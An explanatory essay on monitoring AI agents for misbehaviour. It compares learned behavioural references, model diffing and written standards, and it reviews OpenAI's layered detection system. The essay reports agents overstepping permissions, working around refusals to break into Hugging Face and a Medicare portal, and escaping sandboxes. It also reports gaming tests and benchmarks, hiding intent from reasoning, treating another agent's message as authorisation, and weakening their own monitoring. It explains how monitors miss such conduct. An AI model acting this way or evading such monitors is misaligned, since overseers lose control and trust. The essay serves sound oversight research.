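An agent that misbehaves at a constant rate is the hardest to catch. The daily number of alerts stays at 10, and with the overlapping scores described above, the monitor catches eight or nine of the 50 bad runs. If the bad runs don't look unusual at all, the monitor flags them at the same 1% rate as any other run. Finding this misbehaviour requires evidence from outside the agent's own record, such as a comparison with another model or a human review of the runs.

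Some misbehaviour appears only under a condition that did not arise while the reference was being collected. The reference then contains no examples of it, so a monitor can detect it as a deviation. If the agent began rewriting tests in 5% of runs in its second month, a monitor with a clean reference and the same overlapping scores would catch about 19 of the 50 bad runs each day, and alerts would rise from 10 a day to 28.

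OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company found the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. A reference made from short, solvable tasks would contain little of that behaviour.

However, the condition is itself a change, so honest attempts would also score high, as they do on other hard tasks. Someone would still have to work out which runs are bad.

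An agent might also behave well only while the company collects the reference, for example because it recognises that it may be under test (evaluation awareness). Measuring deviation suits this case well, because the agent's good conduct supplies a clean reference and its later misbehaviour departs from it. However, the alerts would begin when the agent moved from testing to live work, when much else changes as well. The company might attribute them to the new surroundings and raise the threshold.

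Such an agent also has to detect when collection ends. If the company collects its reference from live work without announcing a test period, the agent has no obvious cue. It may then behave well throughout, or misbehave throughout and contaminate the reference.

### Overstepping by ordinary agents

An AI can misbehave constantly without scheming. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents exceed their permissions when no attacker is involved. In one illustration, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record the agent needs, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. In the paper, "authorization drift" means this widening of access within a single run, not a change over months.

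The benchmark has 648 tasks. Each offers a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that the agent has no authority to take. A run counts as overstepping if the agent makes any tool call on a forbidden list. Across 25,207 runs by 13 models, the more capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. They usually had an alternative, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without overstepping.

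The repeated attempts matter most for a reference. Each model tried the tasks four times, and its overall rate of overstepping had a standard deviation of less than two percentage points between rounds. For the three models that overstepped most, tasks that led to overstepping at least once did so in 83% to 86% of attempts on average. This looks much more like a steady disposition than occasional accidents.

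Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those models, completed 92% of its runs, but only 40% were both complete and within bounds. About 57% of the runs in a reference made from its successes would therefore involve overstepping. With a 1% threshold, the α/ε cap would keep detection below 2%. A test for change between the first round and the second would find almost nothing, and a cleaning method that treats the majority as normal would favour the runs that overstepped.

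Real references are probably much cleaner than this. Cao and colleagues built the benchmark as a stress test and kept only tasks whose shortcuts had tempted trial models, so its rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. In a human audit of 20 tasks, the permitted route was feasible in only 70%. But the study may have missed some overstepping, because its list of forbidden calls can't include shortcuts the designers didn't foresee. For monitoring, the consistency across attempts is more useful than the rates themselves, because a test for change would miss even a much lower rate if it stayed the same.

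### A refusal treated as background noise

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

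According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks had told the agent "no" and the agent had found a way around them. The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and it acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the company's security team documented the breach only in August, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. A reference drawn from those runs before the review could have included this run as ordinary research.

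Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor should have treated being "denied access, then tried a different way again" as a red flag, not as routine. The reports don't say that OpenAI was using a learned reference, so the case is not evidence that one failed, but a learned reference could fail by treating such repeated attempts as normal.

Agents' calls fail all the time, and users often want the agent to try another route. The coding agent does its job if it downloads the same package from an approved mirror when a package server is down, but not if it searches old files for another password after the company refuses to give it one. A monitor that records only "call failed, agent tried again" can't distinguish these cases, and its reference will contain thousands of harmless retries.

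Recording refusals separately from technical faults would help, but it would not be enough if the agent had been working around refusals since its first day, because workarounds would be common in the reference too. Somebody has to decide that a workaround after a refusal deserves an alert however often it happens.

### What a contaminated reference can still detect

Defenders of deviation monitoring can reply that it was never meant to judge whether the agent was aligned to begin with. Even with a contaminated reference, it can catch worsening, hijacking and new faults, and the mixture formula supports this. If the share of bad runs doubles from 5% to 10%, ε′ − ε is no longer zero. With the overlapping scores used above, daily alerts rise from 10 to about 18, against normal daily variation of about 3, so the company would notice within days. A rise from 5% to 6% adds fewer than two alerts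 a day and might take a month to notice.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of the agent, perhaps by planting instructions in a bug report that it reads. If the agent then sends the company's source code to an unfamiliar server, that run resembles nothing in the reference, however many rewritten tests the reference contains. The same applies to a new fault, such as a software update that makes the agent delete files it used to leave alone. In both cases, the company only needs to know that the behaviour has changed.

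Contamination still makes new faults harder to detect here, because the raised threshold applies to every kind of fault. In the worked example, a new fault that scores 4 on average would have a 95% chance of triggering an alert with a clean reference and an 85% chance with the contaminated one.

Tolerated misbehaviour can also hide a hijacking. If an email agent has searched managers' mailboxes since its first day, a hijacker can have it run the same searches, and the monitor will score them as normal.

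## Can an earlier version or another model serve as the reference?

Comparing the coding agent with its own past behaviour won't reveal a fault it has had since its first day, but comparing it with a different model might. The company could give both the same 500 tasks. If the agent rewrites failing tests in 25 runs (5%) and the other model does so in 5 (1%), a difference that large is unlikely to arise by chance.

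Suppose a share ε of the agent's runs and a share ε_C of the comparator's runs are bad in the same way. Write G and G_C for the two systems' acceptable runs and B for the bad ones. The difference between the agent's runs D and the comparator's runs C is

D − C = (ε − ε_C)(B − G) + (1 − ε_C)(G − G_C)

The part containing B − G comes from the fault, and it is zero if both systems have the fault equally often. The part containing G − G_C comes from harmless differences, such as a habit of writing longer comments, which someone has to separate from the fault. An ideal comparator would therefore work much like the agent but lack its faults. Such a comparator is hard to find because closely related models tend to share both habits and faults.

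### The model before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task or behaviour. If the software company fine-tuned an open model on its own code, it can compare the result with the original. If the fine-tuned model tends to rewrite tests because of the company's data, that tendency should be weaker in the original. Both models will have any tendency that came from the original developer's training.

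The comparison can work even when the fault never shows in the output. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary text and look at the scores they give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For token v after text x, the change is

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_tuned,v(x) − ℓ_original,v(x)

where ℓ is the score. The method counts which tokens most often have the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. On models with hidden biases that researchers had injected, the method picked out tokens related to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions.

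*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) instead subtracts the models' weights to find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them. While the tuned model is in use, the monitor tracks how strongly each input activates those directions and flags any input outside the range seen so far. Across 13 models with planted backdoors, it flagged between 44% and 100% of responses to the trigger on first occurrence, and fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. The monitor then widens its range to include what it has just flagged, so it may miss the same trigger the next time. If an attacker uses the trigger while the monitor is still learning the range, the monitor may never flag it.

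Most companies that rent a model from a large developer can't use either method, because they have no access to the original model or to the weights.

### The previous release

Comparing a new release with the one before it shows what the update changed. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that an automated comparison with the previous version might have caught this before release. But successive releases often share training data and methods, so a fault that came from either can persist through several releases without appearing as a change.

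When two releases differ, the older one isn't necessarily right. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had versions of Claude review the same 24 research papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A monitor that used Opus 4.6 as its reference would have flagged most of the newer model's rejections, although the newer model was closer to the stated rate. The gap came from the models rather than the set-up, because changes to the prompts moved any one model's acceptance share by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

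Smaller gaps may only be noise, since a model sometimes answers the same question differently when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 releases in which the same version gave different answers when rerun 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Differences at those rates would appear even if nothing had changed. The company can measure this noise by running one version twice on the same questions.

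It also has to know which version it is running. The same paper describes testing ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. A provider can start using the same name for an updated model, so a reference labelled only with that name may mix data from two systems.

### Models from other developers

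A model from another developer is the most likely to lack a fault that came from one developer's choices. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They found a pattern in Qwen that controlled censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. They also found a pattern in Llama that, when amplified, made the model assert American superiority. Either pattern would have looked normal in a comparison with related models.

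However, models from different companies can share an origin. In the same study, researchers found the censorship pattern in a DeepSeek model by comparing it with an OpenAI model. DeepSeek had built its model on Qwen3. If the researchers had compared it with Qwen3-8B instead, they could have missed the pattern because both models might have shown it.

Models without a common ancestor can still share habits. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick a word, and 27 answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. This shared habit is harmless, but it suggests that the models in a large panel may not be very independent of each other. Parikh also found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, and how it does so depends on the lab. A company worried that its agent gives in too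 easily may therefore learn more by comparing it with an older model than with a rival's current one.

Outside models may also be becoming less independent. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) measured distances between models' responses and found that different model families have grown closer over time.

In the permission tests by Cao and colleagues, the more capable models all overstepped often, so any one of them would have looked fairly normal compared with another. But on most tasks, at least one model stayed within bounds. Comparing against several models is therefore safer than comparing against one, provided that people examine the models that differ from the rest and don't treat the majority's behaviour as the standard.

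### Hodoscope: sending the differences to people

The 25 rewritten tests in the opening example are easy to count once somebody knows to look for them, but harder to notice among thousands of tool calls. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that helps with this by comparing groups of runs, which may come from different models on the same tasks or from one model under different conditions.

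The tool splits each run into single actions. A language model summarises what the agent did and why, leaving out names of files and projects, so that two agents running tests on different software get nearly the same summary. An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of numbers that places similar actions close together, and the tool projects these lists onto a two-dimensional map. For each group g, it estimates the density f_g(p) of the group's actions at every point p and subtracts the average density of the other K − 1 groups:

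Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [sum of the other groups' densities at p] / (K − 1)

Reviewers look at examples from the areas where Δ_g is high, or work through a ranked list that favours those areas but still includes examples from across the map.

Suppose 6% of the coding agent's actions fall in the area for editing existing tests, compared with 1%, 2% and 0% for three other models. If we treat these shares as densities, the agent is 5 points above the other models' average of 1, so the area stands out. If all four models are at 6%, the difference is zero. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their signal weakens when a misbehaviour is equally common in every group.

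The tool's main discovery was in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software libraries and asks agents to write it again. The benchmark's designers had left each project's version history in place. On the map, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions that searched this history, and a few examples showed that the agent was copying the original code from it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

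Four other models, including ones from OpenAI and DeepSeek, each lost about 12.5 points. Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks and that each of these models lost two. So the comparators probably had some of the same fault. The cluster still stood out because MiniMax-M2.5 relied on the history much more heavily, so a comparator can be useful even if it has some of the fault being monitored.

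A language model acting as judge might not have raised the alarm. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar version-history search from another benchmark, it described the action as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit.

To measure the review effort saved, they counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. The table gives averages for three benchmarks.

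| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without subtracting other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The middle row complicates the case for outside comparators, though, because subtracting the other groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where honest work cannot pass the tests. The comparison there was between GPT-5 on impossible tasks and GPT-5 on ordinary ones. On the two benchmarks that compared different models, nearly all of the saving came from favouring actions that the agent repeated often. The experimenters also knew that the group they searched contained misbehaviour, whereas the company wouldn't know which group to search or when to stop.

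Once reviewers have confirmed a fault, they can remove similar runs from the reference or give examples of the fault to a monitor that reads runs directly. The examples need testing because they can make a monitor worse. At a 5% false alarm rate, six examples raised the share of cheating runs that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%, but lowered the share that the stronger GPT-5.4-mini caught from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have narrowed the stronger model's attention to the tricks shown.

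### Automated searches for differences

Model diffing is the automated search for systematic differences between two models. Its text-based methods need only the models' answers, so a company can use them on rented models.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the method grouped similar differences and turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "the tuned model gives harmful advice". A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also uses separate prompts for proposing and testing differences. Separate prompts matter because a search through thousands of answers will always turn up some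 patterns that occur only by chance in that sample.

For each hypothesis, Kempf and colleagues record how often the difference appears and how often it then points to the right model. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the difference described by the harmful-advice hypothesis appeared in only 17 of the 500 new pairs (3.4%), but it pointed to the right model every time. A fault this rare would hardly change an average over all answers.

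The method failed on a version of Google's Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The method detected shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption. The assumption never appeared in the answers to those prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to reduce this dependence on fixed prompts with an agent that writes its own. The agent prompts both models for up to ten rounds, tests possible differences and may report that it found none. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models. It was almost always better at finding subtle planted habits, such as a changed indentation style in Python code, than a similar agent that could prompt only one model. It still missed the Gemma model's assumption about users.

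On real releases, these searches mostly find the harmless differences in the formula above. Kempf and colleagues found that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The DeepMind agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added crisis helpline numbers when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Whether this change is an improvement depends on policy.

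Internal methods compare activations, so they might catch a disposition that rarely shows up in the text. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder, a network that learns a common dictionary of recurring activation patterns, called features, for two models. An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat features as shared even when they belong to only one model. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each model and prevents the other model from using it. On simulated data where they knew which features belonged to which model, it recovered more of the features that belonged to only one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

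They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a fault is worse than making an unnecessary check. However, Anthropic says one comparison can produce thousands of features, and only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. The software company might be able to check them once per release, but not every day.

### Results on models with planted faults

On real models, nobody knows how many differences a search has missed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One of these behaviours closely matches the coding agent's fault. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution.

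An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58.0% with the best added tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target model to continue. The investigator examined one model at a time, so these are success rates for auditing without a comparator.

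The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest kind, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation.

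Some tools made the investigator less successful. One pushed a model's activations towards honesty, and success fell to 22.3% overall, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued these false leads. The investigator also sometimes failed to use good evidence. For the model that faked test results, an internal tool displayed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

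Comparing the altered models with a reference helped with some of them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the dominant direction in which the two models' weights differ. This worked much better than earlier methods on models trained with documents, but was close to the baseline on models trained with demonstrations. The paper's other method, which exaggerates differences between the models' output scores, performed about as well. It also worked without the original model, using a reference given a safety prompt, which could help auditors who have only the finished model.

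*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters towards a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will show it more readily. This separated seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen3-14B. The auditor has to suspect the right behaviour first, so the method is better suited to checking for a suspected behaviour than to discovering an unknown one.

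All these tests are easier than the company's problem in one respect. The experimenters planted the fault themselves, so they knew the unmodified model lacked it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that faults planted by this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that emerge gradually.

### How the choice of predecessor changes the verdict

A developer with several earlier models can reach different verdicts on a new one without changing the test. Anthropic ran its recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment, and counted how often each used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported these rates:

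| Model | Scenarios with out-of-sandbox credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The new model's rate is 92% lower than Mythos 5's but practically the same as Opus 5.5's. The difference from Opus 5.5 is 0.2 percentage points, or about four scenarios in 1,800, which is well within sampling error. A company that already uses Opus 5.5 should therefore expect no improvement on this measure from switching to the new model.

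Even the large fall is hard to interpret, because some of the difference from Mythos 5 could come from Mythos 5.2 being better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model outside its own release, and Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The rates also don't carry over to ordinary work, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping.

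Whether Mythos 5.1 looked better or worse also depended on which model it was compared with. In its automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. A developer can avoid picking the most flattering comparison by naming the comparison model before running the test and also reporting comparisons with the other models.

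Comparing each model only with the last could also let small losses build up over successive releases. Anthropic presents its alignment case for Mythos 5.2 as a set of changes from the previous assessment. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes this format but fears that each marginal change will be dismissed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Comparison with the older Sonnets is enough to support the claim that the risk is higher, but the claim that it is very low needs a standard that doesn't come from another model.

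## Can a written standard replace observed behaviour as the reference?

Such a standard can come from the people responsible for the system. The software company can write down what its coding agent may do and judge each run against that text, however the agent or any other model has behaved before. The text can take several forms:

| Form | Example for the coding agent | How a monitor applies it |
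|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read the code, but not the customer database | Software compares each tool call with a list |
| Task scope | Fix the login bug and leave the payment code alone | A reviewer compares the change with the request |
| Behaviour specification | Never misreport finished work | A reviewer interprets a general principle |
| Reviewer's instructions | Flag any run that weakens a failing test | A reviewer follows them directly |

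The reviewer is usually a language model that reads the run. Permissions don't need a reviewer, and a company can often enforce them directly instead of watching for breaches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring for this purpose. But permissions are coarse. The coding agent must be able to edit tests, because a test has to change when the software's intended behaviour changes. A list of allowed calls can't distinguish that edit from one that hides a bug, so a person or a model has to read the run.

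### Why constant misbehaviour stays visible

Suppose a reviewer flags a share r of bad runs and a share f of acceptable ones. If a share ε of the day's n runs are bad, the number of alerts is

n[εr + (1 − ε)f]

Both r and f depend on the instructions and the reviewer. Unlike a threshold set on past runs, they don't change with how often the agent has misbehaved. With r = 80% and f = 1%, the reviewer correctly flags 40 of the coding agent's 50 bad runs a day and raises about 10 false alerts. The deviation monitor with a 1% threshold could catch at most 10 of the 50. If the agent had rewritten tests in every run since its first day, the reviewer would flag 80% of its runs, while the deviation monitor would still flag 1%.

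In the permission tests by Cao and colleagues, a list of forbidden calls exposed the overstepping even though its rate barely changed between rounds.

Written categories also helped OpenAI investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents increasingly probed hidden files, network settings and the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. A reference collected from the finished model would probably have included such probing as ordinary work. A monitor given a description of the behaviour could count it at every stage, although OpenAI had improved that monitor using what it learned from the incident.

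### How OpenAI's system applies a standard

A working example is the four-layer system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). The early layers use little computing power and cover a lot of activity, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. Everything they flag goes to the next layer, along with a random 5% of the rest. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, and the random share could reveal what they miss. Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the next layer, as do frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the newest models learn from rewards.

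Layer 1 is the reviewer model that searches for named faults such as deception. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. For Codex and frontier training, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

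If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent takes over at Layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, run code in isolation and look up the purpose of an evaluation. The purpose matters because some cybersecurity tests ask the agent to break into a computer, which would be misconduct in most tasks. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need a quick response and another for behaviour that deserves research even if it poses no immediate danger.

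For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the conversation with network logs and other external records, which helps when an agent's account is incomplete or false. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some can pause the agent's work automatically.

False alarms limit how far OpenAI can use those alerts. Diario TI reported that only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page staff only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. Internal Codex use is the closest match to the software company's coding agent, so even with this system, a serious breach by such an agent might go unnoticed until somebody looked.

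### The replay of the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were attempting ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. They were allowed to attack the assigned software but not another company. Some of them recognised this, and one described its use of a leaked Hugging Face credential as "potentially outside intended scope" before returning to its goal. A reviewer could find that suspicious without knowing how agents usually behave.

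However, OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations, so nothing was applying the written standard. The agents regained internet access on 8 July 2026. Eleven days later, on 19 July, security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving credentials, and that alert led to their discovery.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its strengthened system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to stop the agents.

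The result supports the claim that the current monitors can recognise this incident. It is weaker evidence that they would recognise a future one, because OpenAI had already studied this incident in detail and used what it learned to improve its monitoring. As Diario TI noted, nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

A live case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, which computers send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment. But the boundary was unusually clear, since any outside connection broke it, and we can't tell from one success how many violations the monitors missed.

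### When the boundary is unclear

A monitor that checks runs against a boundary is unreliable if the boundary is poorly defined. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem in an evaluation where models had to break into three connected systems. AISI normally leaves internet access on so that models can download tools. Lupa.cz's *OpenAI přiznala další úniky AI agentů z testovacího prostředí na internet* reports that AISI acknowledged the brief had not stated precisely enough how the agents could use the internet and what was forbidden. In 10 of 122 runs, models carried out 19 unapproved attacks on the internet.

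A reviewer with the same brief could probably have inferred that downloading tools didn't include attacking strangers. Smaller steps are harder to judge. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token available and used it to open accounts with outside network providers. A reviewer might reasonably have treated this as part of getting the tools for the job.

The standard also has to say who can authorise actions beyond those it allows. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first welcomed this as authorisation and continued. A reviewer told only to check for authorisation could make the same mistake. It needs to know that only the user or the operator can grant permission, not another agent.

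Delegating tasks in vague terms causes similar trouble. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes agents that read loosely worded instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. OpenAI then gave its reviewer more specific instructions.

Clearer text can help the agent as well as the reviewer. On a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with the production ChatGPT system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the system prompt contributed.

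For the coding agent, the rule "don't cheat on tests" leaves a lot to interpretation. The rule "Change an existing test only if the request changes the behaviour it checks, and report every such change" is easier to apply, but it will still produce some false alarms, for example when the agent rightly fixes a test that was wrong from the start.

### Contradictions in a published specification

Some developers publish a general specification of how their models should behave and train the models to follow it. A monitor could use the same document as its reference, but general principles can conflict. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic search for such conflicts.

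The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real use and generated more than 300,000 queries that set two values against each other. One query asked whether an internet provider should charge low-income communities less. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured doing so for the sake of equal access, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability. For each value, they scored the answers of twelve models from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour) and used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. On more than 220,000 queries, at least two models differed meaningfully, and on more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

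The team also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's public specification. All five broke it 5 to 13 times as often on the queries with high disagreement. In many of these cases, the specification contradicted itself or allowed several readings, and the study found thousands of such problems. For instance, a user may ask for risky information that also has a legitimate research use. Refusing conflicts with the principle of assuming good intentions, while answering may conflict with the safety rules. A monitor that enforced both principles could flag either response because of a fault in the specification rather than the model.

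Three models served as judges of whether the answers complied, and they often disagreed. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − P_c) / (1 − P_c)

Here P is the average share of cases on which two judges agree, and P_c is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If half of the verdicts were "compliant", P_c would be 0.5 and P would be 0.71, so two judges would give opposite verdicts on an average of 29% of cases. In one case where the judges disagreed, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a principle about acting like a conscientious employee and accepted an answer that pushed back against the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the answer because the user had only asked for a change to supplied text, and the specification allows such requests.

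These figures don't measure how often a specification fails in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the queries to create conflict. The values came from Claude's conversations, and Claude models did most of the judging of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that models can differ for reasons other than the specification, such as their training data. A rule against using somebody else's password should cause far fewer disputes than a choice between fairness and profit. Still, a company could use the same method by giving several models the same awkward cases and rewriting the parts of the standard on which their answers diverge.

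### Testing the reviewer

Replacing the reviewer model can change the verdicts even if the instructions stay the same, as happened when different versions of Claude reviewed the same research papers. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. It attributed part of the advantage to a monitoring prompt optimised for Sol. According to Diario TI, the company gave no detection rates.

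In a study summarised in OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score by unintended means, though it missed subtle cases. Detection rates for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, ranged from 71% to 81%, and all of those cases were synthetic. There were about three false alarms for every two correct alerts, so only 40% of alerts were correct.

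A reviewer may also share the faults of the agent it reviews. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal deployment, would detect a rogue deployment and deserve trust. A reviewer can also miss a fault because it lacks the relevant knowledge, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the version-history search.

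The company can measure some of this by giving the reviewer cases with known answers. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. For the coding agent, engineers might collect 100 runs in which they know that the agent weakened a test and 100 honest runs that include legitimate test edits. Suppose the reviewer flags 80 of the bad runs and 1 of the honest ones. If it later flags a share q of live runs, the company can estimate the share that are really bad:

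ε = (q − f) / (r − f)

With q at 5%, the estimate is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 5%. But a reviewer with a true false alarm rate of 3% would still have about a one in five chance of flagging no more than one of 100 honest runs. If the true rate were 3%, the same q would mean that only 2.6% of runs were bad. When misbehaviour is uncommon, the estimate therefore depends heavily on having enough honest test cases. The planted faults must also be as hard to spot as real ones, or the company will overestimate r.

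Test results can go out of date as models change. A reviewer that reads an agent's reasoning loses evidence if the agent learns to leave its intentions out of that reasoning. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit rewards without revealing it in their reasoning, so it doesn't lower the reward of a training sample that triggers a misalignment monitor. It also says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

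### Faults that nobody wrote down

A written standard defines good behaviour, but people still need to observe behaviour to find the faults that the standard doesn't mention. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. Its proposed method has a reasoning model look for signs in users' reactions that an answer didn't help them, even if the users haven't noticed a problem. These reactions can point to faults but don't prove them, since a proper refusal can annoy a user too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines tests for known risks with observation during training and deployment.

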